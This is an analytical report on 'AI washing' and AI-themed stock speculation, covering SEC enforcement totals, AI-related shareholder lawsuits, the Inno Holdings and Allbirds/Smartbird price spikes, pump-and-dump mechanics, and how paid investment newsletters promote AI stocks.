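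When announcing the charges against Saniger, Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, nevertheless claimed a wider effect. He said that this type of deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs" and ultimately impedes AI development. This is the discounting hypothesis, and the Department of Justice offered no evidence for it. Nate failed to raise more money after The Information cast doubt on its AI, but investors had good reason to avoid Nate whatever they thought of other AI companies. Testing Podolsky's claim would require knowing whether the same investors then turned down companies whose AI worked.

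## Enforcement counts and shareholder lawsuits: how much is caught

Each case file describes only one firm, so measuring how common AI washing is requires counting cases. The SEC publishes its total number of enforcement actions every year, and researchers count shareholder lawsuits. Since 2024, the SEC's total has fallen by 40%, while shareholder lawsuits about AI have become more frequent.

### What the SEC's totals contain

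The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The law firm WilmerHale compares the last three years in *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Monetary relief ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.095 billion |
| Relief after the SEC's adjustments | Not given | $2.7 billion | $860 million |
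| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The $17.9 billion is a record, but Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of it to one judgment in the old Ponzi scheme case against Robert Allen Stanford. The adjusted figure excludes that judgment and amounts that other courts had already ordered defendants to pay. By comparison, the AI-washing penalties on Delphia, Global Predictions and the two men behind Rimar total only $710,000, and Presto paid nothing.

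The total number of SEC actions in fiscal 2026 included 113 follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar people from the industry after a conviction or injunction elsewhere, leaving 235 standalone cases. According to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*, the agency filed more than half of its fiscal 2025 actions under its previous chair, before the change of president in January 2025. Departures cut the agency's headcount by about 15% between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*.

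Some of the decline probably comes from cases that the new leadership no longer wants to bring. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces the agency's criticism of its previous leadership for bringing 95 actions since fiscal 2022 against firms that failed to keep records of staff messages. Dropping such cases lowers the total without affecting companies that lie about their AI.

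### Who looks for AI washing

In February 2025 the SEC created the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, with about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists. The crypto and cyber unit it replaced had about 50, according to *SEC Launches Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit Aimed at Safeguarding Investors* (Graham, Rubin and colleagues, 2025). The new unit's first priority is fraud "committed using" technologies such as AI (SEC, 2025). Read literally, that phrase describes a deepfaked adviser better than a company that exaggerates what its software can do, but the SEC later listed the Nate case among its work on emerging technologies.

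The Retail Fraud Working Group followed on 7 July 2026. It draws on staff from across the agency to find new cases and coordinate existing ones. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Forms New Retail Fraud Working Group to Target Investor Fraud* (2026) lists its subjects as offering frauds, pump and dumps, market manipulation and breaches of duty by advisers and brokers. These categories are based on misconduct rather than technology, and sham AI trading platforms clearly count as offering frauds. The group revives one of the same name that operated during the first Trump administration, according to Finance Magnates' *SEC Brings Back Its Retail Fraud Squad After Years Dormant*.

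On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was also examining what AI companies themselves disclose to investors. If companies withhold material information, he said, "then enforcement will be present". Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, places the remark in the context of fears of an AI bubble fed by circular deals, in which AI companies finance one another's purchases. Reuters identified no company, filing or deal under examination, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). A case about circular deals would concern how solid a company's revenue is, even if its AI worked exactly as described.

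### Counting the AI-washing cases

The SEC's annual results don't include a separate figure for AI washing, so the table below counts individual SEC actions from March 2024 to the end of September 2026, by calendar year. A case is clear if the SEC alleged or found AI washing, and borderline if AI featured in the firm's name or sales pitch but the charges were mainly about something else. The sources are the case files already described, Quinn Emanuel's survey and the SEC's litigation releases.

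| Year | Clear cases | Borderline cases | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Delphia, Global Predictions, Kubient, Rimar | Joonko | 4 to 5 |
| 2025 | Presto, Nate, PGI | AI Wealth and associated clubs and platforms, AI Investment Education Foundation, AI Financial Education Foundation | 3 to 6 |
| 2026, to September | Privvy, Cryptoaiml, TSAI Pro | GenesisAI | 3 to 4 |

That makes 10 to 15 cases out of the 1,387 actions the SEC filed in the three fiscal years, or about 1%.

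Small decisions about which cases to include change these numbers considerably. Joonko is borderline because the SEC called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Bloomberg's *SEC actions hint at looming "AI washing" crackdown* (2024), published that June, counted three companies accused of AI washing since March, presumably including Joonko; under a stricter definition, the count would have been two. PGI is in the table because the government alleged that its AI platform did not exist, but the SEC's summary of the case in its annual results mentions only crypto and foreign exchange.

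The two foundations are even harder to classify. In *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) and *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026), the SEC describes default judgments over false statements in Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the agency. A search for "AI" finds both, but the charges may have nothing to do with what either firm said about technology. The first foundation is also a defendant in the SEC's *Morocoin Tech Corp.; Berge Blockchain Technology Co., Ltd.; Cirkor Inc* (2025), the lawsuit that includes AI Wealth, so it appears twice in a count of actions but once in a count of firms.

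The table is surely incomplete. It omits *SEC v. Tadrus*, which *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of how AI appears in US federal court opinions, names as another lawsuit over AI capabilities. Quinn Emanuel's survey does not mention the case either. The table deliberately excludes purely criminal cases.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought its own AI cases, some of which closely resemble investment fraud. Global Investigations Review's *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (2025) cites three from 2024, against Ascend Ecom, Rytr and Evolv. Ascend allegedly sold people online shops with the promise that its AI tools would help them earn a passive income. Like investors, its customers put up money and expected a profit from someone else's work, but the SEC's figures don't include them. Evolv sold security scanners. Rytr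 offered a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, and the complaint against it concerned what the AI did, not whether it existed. According to the compliance site Shadow AI Watch, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025 but continued to bring other AI cases. Adding the FTC's cases to the SEC's would give a larger total, but it would be less clear what that total measured.

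### Shareholder lawsuits

In a securities class action, a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while the company was allegedly misleading investors. The consultancy Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School's Securities Class Action Clearinghouse jointly count these lawsuits. Cornerstone's midyear report, *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), gives the following totals for AI-related lawsuits.

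| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Cornerstone Research notes that 2026 is on pace for 30 lawsuits, but that projection deserves some suspicion. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* shows that shareholders filed 12 of the 16 lawsuits of 2025 in the first half of the year. The same arithmetic at midyear would have predicted 24 for 2025.

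The category "related to AI" is also much wider than AI washing. Of the 15 lawsuits in the first half of 2026, six were only about data centres, hardware or other infrastructure. The other nine concerned the development or use of AI, but such lawsuits can be about matters other than exaggerated technology, such as costs or sales. By Cornerstone's categories, therefore, at most nine of the 15 were about AI washing.

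AI-related lawsuits made up 13% of the main category of filings but accounted for 73%, or $385 billion, of the fall in market value at the end of the periods in dispute. Measured from each share's peak, the fall was $1,349 billion, and two lawsuits accounted for $1,235 billion of that. These figures count the whole decline in the companies' value, whether or not a false statement caused it, and they don't separate small investors' losses from those of pension funds.

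Class actions also catch a different kind of company than the SEC does. Lawyers have little reason to sue unless a listed share has fallen sharply and the company or its insurer can pay. Nate was private, and the sham trading platforms had no listed shares and little money that plaintiffs could recover. All 15 lawsuits from early 2026 relied on Section 10(b), the part of the 1934 Act behind Rule 10b-5, so the plaintiffs must prove more than the negligence that was enough for the SEC's case against Presto.

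Many of these lawsuits depend on whether a statement was puffery. One example is *In re Upstart Holdings Securities Litigation*, in which a federal court in Ohio ruled in 2023. Upstart ran a lending marketplace whose AI model estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Its shares collapsed in 2022 as interest rates rose, and shareholders claimed that the company had oversold the model. The judge treated some of the general praise as puffery but allowed the shareholders to pursue claims over statements about what the model could do, including how well it coped with changes in the economy. Unlike a claim that a model is impressive, a claim that it coped with such changes can be checked against loan records. The ruling came before trial, when a judge has to assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so it did not establish that Upstart had misled anyone.

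The same test would apply to Cerence, whose shareholders objected to its description of "artificial-intelligence powered virtual assistants". An engineer could check whether AI powered the assistants. *Visible to the Court* found about 14 investor cases of this general type in court opinions, far fewer than the 72 lawsuits in Cornerstone's table. The samples differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that many lawsuits end before a judge writes an opinion.

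### Why the counts cannot measure prevalence

Suppose 400 firms make false claims about AI in a given year. If the SEC detects 2% of them and charges half of those, it brings four cases, about as many as the table above shows for a typical year. If the number of firms doubles to 800 but the SEC, with other priorities, charges only a quarter of those it detects, the count is still four (800 × 0.02 × 0.25). If instead the number of firms stays at 400 and the SEC still charges half of those it detects, but better software raises detection to 6%, the count triples to 12.

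These percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The SEC's figures give only hints. In fiscal 2025 it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19% more than the year before. It filed 456 actions and closed 1,095 investigations without bringing a case, a figure it disclosed for the first time. It did not say how many of either involved AI. A closed investigation may mean that the firm was honest, that the evidence was weak or that the agency chose to use its staff on other work.

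Detection may also change soon. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which applies AI to enforcement, to spot anomalies earlier. If AI-washing cases rise in 2027, the cause could be better detection or more lying, and readers won't be able to tell which from the count alone.

Cases also lag behind the claims they concern, by periods ranging from about two years for Cryptoaiml to almost seven for GenesisAI. For Nate the delay was six years, since the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) dates the first alleged misstatements to spring 2019. A firm that started exaggerating in 2024 might therefore not appear in the figures until 2026, or even 2031. Cases about recent claims understate the typical delay, because any claim from 2024 that has already led to charges is necessarily one of the fast ones. Most of the false claims made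 since ChatGPT set off the rush into AI shares may not have surfaced yet.

At least ten firms or their executives faced SEC charges over false AI claims in about two and a half years. That count is a minimum, and the true number of offenders could be slightly higher or a hundred times higher.

### The dispute over enforcement and disclosure rules

Critics think the SEC is doing too little. The New York State Bar Association article *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* argues for "a far more aggressive stance", with strict transparency rules and vigorous use of existing fraud laws. In December 2025, the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee called current disclosure uneven and recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. Companies would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers,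 where those effects are material. The recommendation does not bind the SEC.

The SEC has so far relied on existing law. In June 2024, its corporate finance staff said that existing disclosure requirements could cover material information about AI, and that companies needed a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. The agency's leaders give little weight to the falling totals. Chairman Paul Atkins, announcing the fiscal 2026 results, called actions and financial remedies "important measures of activity" but "not the only or most telling measures" (SEC, 2026). *SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that Woodcock had already told a conference in May that the change in the agency's approach was deliberate.

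Atkins has a point, because PGI's case, with 90,000 investors, and Rimar's, with 45, each count as one. A high count therefore does not prove that enforcement works. But the leadership cannot use a low count as proof that enforcement has become better targeted either, and it has offered no alternative measure for AI washing in particular. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* supports the critics with its finding that accounting and auditing actions fell by 68% in 2025, to ten. The decline is therefore not confined to cases that the new leadership considers trivial, such as those over unsaved text messages, and misleading accounts are much closer to AI washing than those cases are. It is unclear whether the decline reflects less fraud, fewer staff or slower and more careful investigations.

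The case for new disclosure rules depends on which investors they are meant to protect. A required definition of AI would help shareholders of listed companies, who may now have to guess whether "AI" means a trained model or a set of handwritten rules. It would do little for the victims in most of the SEC's cases. Of the ten clear ones, only Presto and Kubient involved companies with publicly traded shares. The others involved investment advisers, a private start-up and trading schemes. An operator who fabricates a trading robot, an auditor and a customer's profits is unlikely to be stopped by another disclosure requirement.

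## Tiny companies promoted as AI investments: trading records and case reports

Trading records show how investors respond within minutes of a tiny company announcing an AI plan, whereas enforcement cases appear years after the claims they concern. But the records contain only prices and volumes, not investors' reasons for buying. One buyer may think the company will make a lot of money from AI while another plans to resell within the hour, and both push the price up.

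### How promotion moves a tiny share

A share's quoted price is the price of its latest trade. In a large company, so many shares are on offer near that price that even a big order barely moves it. A tiny company may have fewer than a million shares available to trade, known as its float. A few hundred eager buyers can buy all the shares on offer at $1.00 and then those at $1.20, and the last price paid becomes the quoted price of every share in the company.

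A hypothetical company has 5 million shares priced at $1.00 each, so it is worth $5 million. Directors and other long-term holders own 4 million, so the float is 1 million. Promoters quietly buy 300,000 shares for about $300,000.

The company then gives people a reason to buy its shares by signing an AI contract or putting "AI" in its name. The announcement may be true, and the company may know nothing about the promoters. The promoters spread the news through paid articles, social media accounts and private chat groups. In some of these groups, members are told to send in screenshots of their purchases.

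Others hold only 700,000 shares of the float, so the new orders raise the price quickly. Because of the jump, the stock appears on lists of the day's biggest gainers, which traders and trading programs watch, so people who never saw the promotion begin to buy too. The price reaches $10, which values the company at $50 million on paper.

The promoters sell their 300,000 shares at an average of $8 and collect $2.4 million. The company may also sell shares. Many small listed companies have an at-the-market programme, under which a broker sells newly issued shares on the exchange at the market price. Suppose this company sells 1 million new shares at an average of $7 and raises $7 million.

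When the promotion stops, few new buyers arrive and the float is now twice as large, so the price falls. The $5 million business now has $7 million in cash, so each of its 6 million shares should be worth $12 million / 6 million = $2.00. If the company wastes the cash, each share is worth $5 million / 6 million = $0.83.

| Holding | Cost or starting value | Outcome if the company keeps the $7 million | Outcome if it wastes the $7 million |
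|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters' 300,000 shares, sold at $8 | $300,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Earlier investor's 50,000 shares | $50,000 | $100,000 | About $41,700 |
| Late buyer's 100 shares, bought at $10 | $1,000 | $200 | About $83 |

The late buyer loses 80% in one case and 92% in the other. The new issue dilutes the earlier investor, whose 50,000 shares fall from 1% of the company to 0.83%. But that investor can still gain, because the people who bought the new shares overpaid. A company may therefore profit from a price spike that it did not plan or use lies to create.

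The promoters in this example are running a pump and dump. Ordinary excitement can produce the same rise and fall in price without any promoters, so no one can tell the two apart from a price chart alone.

### Inno Holdings and the $3 million deal

Inno Holdings, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Hong Kong, began in steel framing for buildings and now trades recycled iPhones. On 8 June 2026, it announced a $3 million agreement with an AI service provider, and its shares rose 3,661% to close at $39.49. FX Leaders' *INHD Soars 3,661% in One Day as $3M AI Deal Sparks Frenzy* gives the day's volume as more than 190 million shares.

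Inno was the customer in the $3 million deal, although anyone who saw only a headline could have taken the sum for income. According to Inno Holdings' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed two days later, the company would pay the provider in five instalments to build an AI agent that sells used phones. Inno would own the software and could cancel on ten days' notice. Benzinga's *Inno Holdings Stock Remains Halted* (2026) compares the deal with Inno's revenue of $2.85 million in fiscal 2025 and net loss of $7 million, and reports that its auditors doubted it could stay in business. The web address listed for its former steel subsidiary led to an Italian-language online casino.

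The share price had not recovered after an earlier AI announcement. In April, Inno Holdings said it was planning an AI initiative for its electronics business but gave no timeline. By 1 May, the shares stood at 7.7 cents and the company was worth about $648,000, according to Stock Analysis' *Inno Holdings Inc. (INHD)* (2026).

The number of Inno shares fell before June. Nasdaq requires a minimum share price of $1, and a company that falls below it can carry out a reverse split, which merges several shares into one and raises the price in proportion. Inno merged every 24 shares into one in December 2025 and every 20 into one on 4 May. The second split cut 8.41 million shares to about 420,000, leaving far fewer available when the buyers came.

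On 15 May, Inno Holdings also set up an at-the-market programme to sell up to $60 million of new shares, more than 90 times its market value at the start of the month. An earlier programme had begun in November 2025. According to the company's balance sheet, new issues increased the number of shares from 539,520 to 7,081,224 in the last quarter of 2025, while the capital paid in by investors grew by $32 million. A shareholder who owned 1% of the company in September and bought no more shares owned less than 0.08% by the end of December.

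Nasdaq halted trading in Inno Holdings at 5:18 p.m. on 8 June and asked the company for more information (Nasdaq, 2026). Inno's board appointed a committee of independent directors to investigate the trading, and the company reported that it knew of no undisclosed development that would explain it. The company repeated this when it announced that trading would resume on 31 July. Neither the halt nor the appointment of the committee is an accusation of fraud against the company.

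Inno's shares were trading at around $7 in August, when Google Finance listed 2.52 million shares outstanding, six times as many as after the May split. It is unclear from these counts whether Inno sold any of the new shares during the spike, when each could have brought in $30 or more, compared with about $1 the day before. By early December the price was $1.74, according to Stock Analysis. Someone who bought at the close on 8 June had lost 96% by then, and someone who bought near the top, above $66, had lost over 97%.

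### The shoe company that became Smartbird

Allbirds made wool trainers and was once worth $4 billion. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its shoes and brand name for $39 million. A company in that position would normally leave the stock market and hand what was left to its shareholders, according to Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026). Allbirds instead announced on 15 April that it would become NewBird AI. It would use $50 million from an unnamed investor to buy graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, and rent out their computing power. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Allbirds had never offered an AI product and had no experience of running data centres. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair called $50 million "a drop in the bucket" for such a business and stopped covering the share.

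Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day After Rebranding Itself as NewBird* reports that Allbirds stock closed that day at $16.99, up 582%, after touching $24.31. The next day it fell to $10.91. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and doubled the planned financing to $100 million, although it still had no customers or data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). The stock jumped again, by nearly 60%, while the company held what Benzinga describes as early talks with possible clients.

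By 28 October, Smartbird's share price was $2.14, lower than before the first announcement, according to Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*. Smartbird is almost certainly the unnamed company in a market blog's September headline, *One AI stock jumped 580%, then lost 85% after changing its name* (Mark, 2026), because both percentages match its price movements.

A fair calculation of losses has to include the dividend of $0.31 per share that Smartbird (2026) declared from the proceeds of the shoe business for anyone holding shares on 25 June. The table assumes that each buyer kept the share until 28 October.

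| When the investor bought | Price paid | Share price plus dividend, 28 October | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | $2.49 | $2.45 | −2% |
| Day's high, 15 April | $24.31 | $2.45 | −90% |
| Close, 15 April | $16.99 | $2.45 | −86% |
| Close, 16 April | $10.91 | $2.45 | −78% |

An investor who bought just before the announcement and held the shares throughout nearly broke even. People who bought during the excitement suffered the large losses, and their money went to whoever sold to them.

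The company itself was one of the sellers. In the June quarter it raised cash by selling shares through an at-the-market programme and by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. This cash, together with the shoe sale, cost cuts and the new strategy, removed the official doubt about whether the company could survive another year. Google Finance listed 8.21 million shares before the AI plan, and there were 11.81 million by late October. If both figures include the same classes of share, the number rose by 44%.

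It isn't clear that Allbirds engaged in AI washing. It described a plan and a "long-term vision" but did not claim to have AI technology already. Inno's filing disclosed who was paying whom. In both cases investors could have read accurate documents and bought anyway, so a rule against false statements would not necessarily have prevented the losses.

Hours after the Allbirds announcement, a small social media company called Myseum announced that it would change its name to Myseum.AI. Its shares also rose, but much less than Allbirds' did.

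### The SEC's trading suspensions

The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days without proving that anyone broke the law. In fiscal 2026, the SEC used this power 13 times over suspected manipulation of companies based in Asia. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Latest SEC Trading Suspensions Should Be a Wake-Up Call for Foreign Issuers* (2026) lists 14 suspensions from September 2025 to February 2026, but the first two, of Smart Digital Group and QMMM Holdings on 26 September 2025, fell in the previous fiscal year. The thirteenth suspension of fiscal 2026 was of Happy City Holdings in June 2026.

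Most of the companies on the law firm's list had raised money on Nasdaq only months earlier, typically at $4.00 a share and through a small underwriter. Shares of TechCreate Group, the most extreme case, rose from $8 to more than $300 in two days. The SEC (2026) cited "unknown persons" on social media who advised people to buy or hold Happy City's shares and send screenshots of their transactions.

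Only one of the 13 suspended companies is easy to connect with AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) describes Robot Consulting, from Japan, as an artificial intelligence company, but doesn't establish whether the people recommending the share ever mentioned AI. Another of the 13, Pitanium, sells cosmetics. QMMM, suspended in the previous fiscal year, rose by nearly 1,000% in under three weeks after it announced a crypto strategy. The suspensions are good evidence that organised groups can move the prices of tiny shares through social media, but almost no evidence that AI is what attracts buyers.

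The companies may also be victims. Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026) argues that a company can suffer lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation because strangers manipulated its shares. Nasdaq has proposed a rule that would let it remove suspended companies from the exchange.

A trading suspension protects investors who have not yet bought the stock, but it also prevents existing shareholders from selling. Bloomberg Government found that in nearly every case, the exchange followed the SEC's suspension with a longer halt of its own. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official, told the outlet that a listing on a major exchange gives a share the "patina of a real company", which makes retail investors particularly vulnerable. Many of the SEC's earlier suspensions targeted penny stocks traded outside the main exchanges.

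### Dot-com names and Long Blockchain

Long before the AI boom, investors bid up the shares of companies that took fashionable names. In the best-known study, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that took an internet name, usually one with ".com" in it, between June 1998 and July 1999. The shares' abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond those expected from the market's movement, added up to about 74% over the ten days around the announcement.

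The gain was similar whether a company did most of its business on the internet or had hardly any connection with it. The name itself seems to have attracted investors. If they had been responding to news about the business, companies that were really moving online should have gained more from a name change than those that were not.

Cooper and his co-authors found no sign that the gains faded afterwards. But every name change in their sample came before the technology market peaked in March 2000, and a share can stay overpriced for as long as a boom lasts. Cooper, Rau and other colleagues also found that after the crash, when internet names had gone out of fashion, shares rose in companies that removed internet references from their names.

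The Smartbird and Inno gains disappeared within months, while AI was still in fashion. Two companies are too few to show that gains from AI names fade faster than gains from dot-com names did, particularly as journalists tend to write about the largest rises. A comparison would need every company that adopted an AI name over a fixed period, including those whose share prices never moved.

Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small drinks company, renamed itself Long Blockchain in December 2017, near the height of a bitcoin boom. Reported gains in its share price range from 200%, in Footwear Magazine, to 500%, in EMARKETER's *Allbirds’ AI pivot shows why brand equity doesn’t transfer across industries*. Some of that gap is probably because one figure uses the day's closing price and the other uses a brief high. Nasdaq delisted the company in 2018, and its blockchain business never began operating.

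In 2021, the SEC charged three men with insider trading in Long Blockchain shares. It alleged that one of them bought 35,000 shares after receiving a tip about the company's new name, then sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of more than $160,000.

### Who buys, and what they lose

Prices show what a buyer at a given moment would have lost, but not how many people bought then. Counting those buyers requires records of individual accounts, which brokers and banks seldom release. Christian Leuz, Steffen Meyer and colleagues obtained such records for *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (2017). They identified 421 pump and dumps between 2002 and 2015 and looked for them in the trades of more than 110,000 private investors at a large German bank.

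Nearly 6% of the active investors had taken part in at least one, and they lost almost 30% on average. A person who bought Inno at the close and held on would have lost 96%. The average loss was much smaller partly because investors buy and sell at many different points, and some sell while the price is still high.

The researchers also found that an investor's existing portfolio and past trading predicted participation better than age, sex and other personal characteristics. They identified several types of participants and thought that some should not count as victims. A person who regularly trades very risky shares for short periods may suspect that a promotion is dishonest and buy anyway, hoping to sell before the price falls.

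These findings predate the AI boom, and customers of one German bank may differ from Americans trading on their phones. Leuz and his colleagues also had to infer motives from trading habits. Still, their study gives reason to doubt that everyone who buys a promoted share believes the promotion.

The only figures on retail investors in the 2026 episodes come from the data firm Vanda, cited by Axios. Retail investors bought $5.2 million of Allbirds shares on the day of the announcement and sold $950,000 the next day. The company's market value rose by about $119 million on the first day (8.21 million shares × $14.50), so retail purchases equaled less than 5% of the increase. Vanda had no data on institutions or automated trading. William Blair's analysts attributed the rise to "some combination of a very shallow float, automated momentum and unchecked hype", naming two causes besides enthusiasm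 for AI.

### Belief in AI or a bet on other buyers

A spike is evidence of what buyers believe about AI only if they bought because of those beliefs. They may instead have bought because they expected to resell soon at a higher price, in which case the quality of the AI plan hardly mattered to them.

The trading volume in Inno suggests a lot of betting. Judging by the August count, the company had at most about 2.5 million shares on 8 June, yet traders exchanged more than 190 million that day. Each share changed hands about 75 times on average, or once every five minutes if all the trading took place in a normal session. The phone-selling software was not due for almost a year, so people who bought and sold within minutes can't have been waiting for it. Such rapid trading accounts for most of the trades but perhaps not most of the buyers, since a few automated programs can generate enormous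 volume while thousands of people buy once and keep their shares.

The Allbirds figures give more support to the idea that buyers believed in the plan. Retail traders' sales on the second day came to only 18% of what they had spent on the first, even though the price was falling. Many may have kept their shares because they believed in the plan, or because they did not want to accept a loss. If Vanda's numbers are net of same-day sales, they also leave out everyone who bought and sold on the first day, the traders most likely to have been gambling.

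Another reason holding time is an imperfect guide is that Nasdaq's halt prevented Inno's shareholders from selling for more than seven weeks. A person who had planned to hold for ten minutes on 8 June would look like a patient investor in the account records.

The history of name changes also supports the explanation that buyers were betting. Share prices have jumped in similar ways after companies took names linked to the internet, blockchain, crypto and now AI, and the dot-com study found that how much of the business matched the name made little difference. Any fashionable word will do for a trader who only needs other people to notice a share, but each of these words worked while the public was excited about the technology behind it. Even a cynical buyer of Allbirds shares was therefore betting that AI would attract others.

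The spike is therefore evidence of what traders think will excite other traders, not of what anyone thinks AI can do. A trader who considers AI overrated could still profit by correctly predicting that others will overrate it. Those others might be making the same calculation, so in principle a price can multiply without any buyer holding an inflated view of the technology.

Some buyers were no doubt sincere, but their mistake was not necessarily about AI. A person who bought Allbirds because they believed demand for computing power would keep growing had a reasonable view of the industry but misjudged this company's chance of profiting from it. This is redirection rather than expectation error. The Allbirds plan included no forecast of what AI would be able to do by any date. Inno's plan did imply that an AI agent can sell used phones, but that is a modest claim by the standards of 2026,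 and people who thought Inno was receiving the $3 million may not have considered it.

A broker could learn much more by surveying customers on the day they bought such a share about how long they meant to keep it, whether they could describe the company's AI plan, and what they expected AI in general to achieve. Comparing their answers with those of customers who bought nothing would show whether buyers of promoted shares have unusual expectations of AI, but not whether the promotion caused those expectations.

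The number of buyers is probably also small. If the average retail purchase of Allbirds on the first day was $1,000, $5.2 million represents 5,200 people. Far more people read about the shoe company's turn to AI than ever owned its shares, and much of the coverage was mocking.

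## What paid newsletters and stock advertisements say about AI

Stock promotions show what buyers were told before they paid the prices that appear in trading records. Newsletter publishers write some of the longest promotions. They also claim that AI as a whole will create enormous wealth, a kind of claim that never came up in the SEC's AI-washing cases.

### From a free article to a subscription

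A newsletter sale usually starts with something free. On 3 October 2026, the stock-tip website Insider Monkey published *10 Most Popular AI Penny Stocks Under $5 to Buy Now* and, eight minutes later, *10 Most Popular AI Penny Stocks to Buy Under $2*. Both open cautiously. The first notes that small suppliers have to turn a useful application into repeatable revenue, and the second distinguishes the size of a technological opportunity from the strength of the case for investing.

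Above each article, however, is a menu link labelled "#1 AI Stock to Buy". It leads to a pitch whose web address contains the words "the 250 trillion AI hype is real", followed by a prediction that in a few years readers will probably wish they had bought the stock. The wording leaves out what the sum, presumably in dollars, measures, which year it refers to and which company will profit, and the only risk it mentions is regretting not buying.

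InvestorPlace, another publisher, also gives away articles. *Who Gets Paid When Musk Builds 10 Million Robots?* (Navellier, 2026) promises evidence that humanoid robots are starting to do real factory work. *Nvidia Moved This Tiny Stock 180% With One Announcement* (Lango, 2026) is about small suppliers that might benefit from Elon Musk's spending on robots. InvestorPlace also advertises in other people's newsletters. The email newsletter Wealth Inside Alert carried several of its pitches, followed by teasers for other promotions, including one for a "backdoor" into SpaceX shares.

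The pitch is a long letter, video or online event about a share that the publisher does not name at first. In one email, InvestorPlace describes a company only as an "obscure AI hardware maker". Withholding the name keeps people reading and stops them from looking up the company's accounts. Some publishers reveal the name for free at the end of a video, while others put it in a report for subscribers. The Motley Fool bundles such a report with Stock Advisor, a newsletter that normally costs $199 a year.

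A newsletter publisher can profit even if nearly everyone ignores its offer, so its claims about AI may reach far more people than subscribe. Suppose it emails a pitch to 1 million people and one in 1,000 subscribes at $199. The publisher earns $199,000 from 1,000 subscribers, and some of the other 999,000 people will have read that AI is worth trillions.

### Who pays, and what the law requires

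A newsletter publisher earns money from its readers whether or not the recommended share rises, while a paid promoter is paid by the company it praises, or by one of its shareholders, and needs people to buy the share soon. Their advertisements can look identical, but US law treats them differently.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most people who sell investment advice to register, but it excludes publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court read this exclusion broadly. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration after criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money, but kept publishing newsletters that recommended shares. The SEC tried to stop him, but the Court ruled that he could continue because he gave all subscribers the same advice rather than tailoring it to their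 finances.

The exclusion covers disinterested commentary that appears regularly. According to the Court, the exclusion does not protect touts or "hit and run tipsters", who send out bulletins from time to time. Publishers that qualify do not have to follow the Marketing Rule for registered advisers.

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act requires anyone who publicises a share in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and its amount. In April 2017, the SEC announced charges against 27 people and firms over favourable articles that companies had secretly paid to have published on investment websites. More than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the writer had received no payment. But a publisher that earns its money from subscribers has no such payment to disclose.

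Newsletter publishers can still commit fraud. In May 2002, Pirate Investor, a subsidiary of the publisher Agora, emailed readers an offer to double their money on an inside tip. Readers who paid $1,000 received a report predicting that shares of the uranium company USEC would jump when the United States and Russia approved a deal. The author, Frank Porter Stansberry, claimed that a USEC executive had confirmed the timing. A federal judge found that he had made this up, and an appeals court upheld the fraud judgment in *SEC v. Pirate Investor* (2009). The defendants had to pay about $1.5 million. The appeals court held that Rule 10b-5 applied even though they had made their money by selling the report, because they wanted readers to buy the shares.

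The FTC can also act against deceptive advertising for the newsletter itself. In 2019 it sued Agora Financial, another company in the Agora group, over books and newsletters marketed to older people. One promotion promised a cure for type 2 diabetes, and another offered a share of "Congress' Secret $1.17 Trillion Giveaway", which the FTC alleged did not exist. In 2021 Agora Financial and its affiliates agreed to pay more than $2 million.

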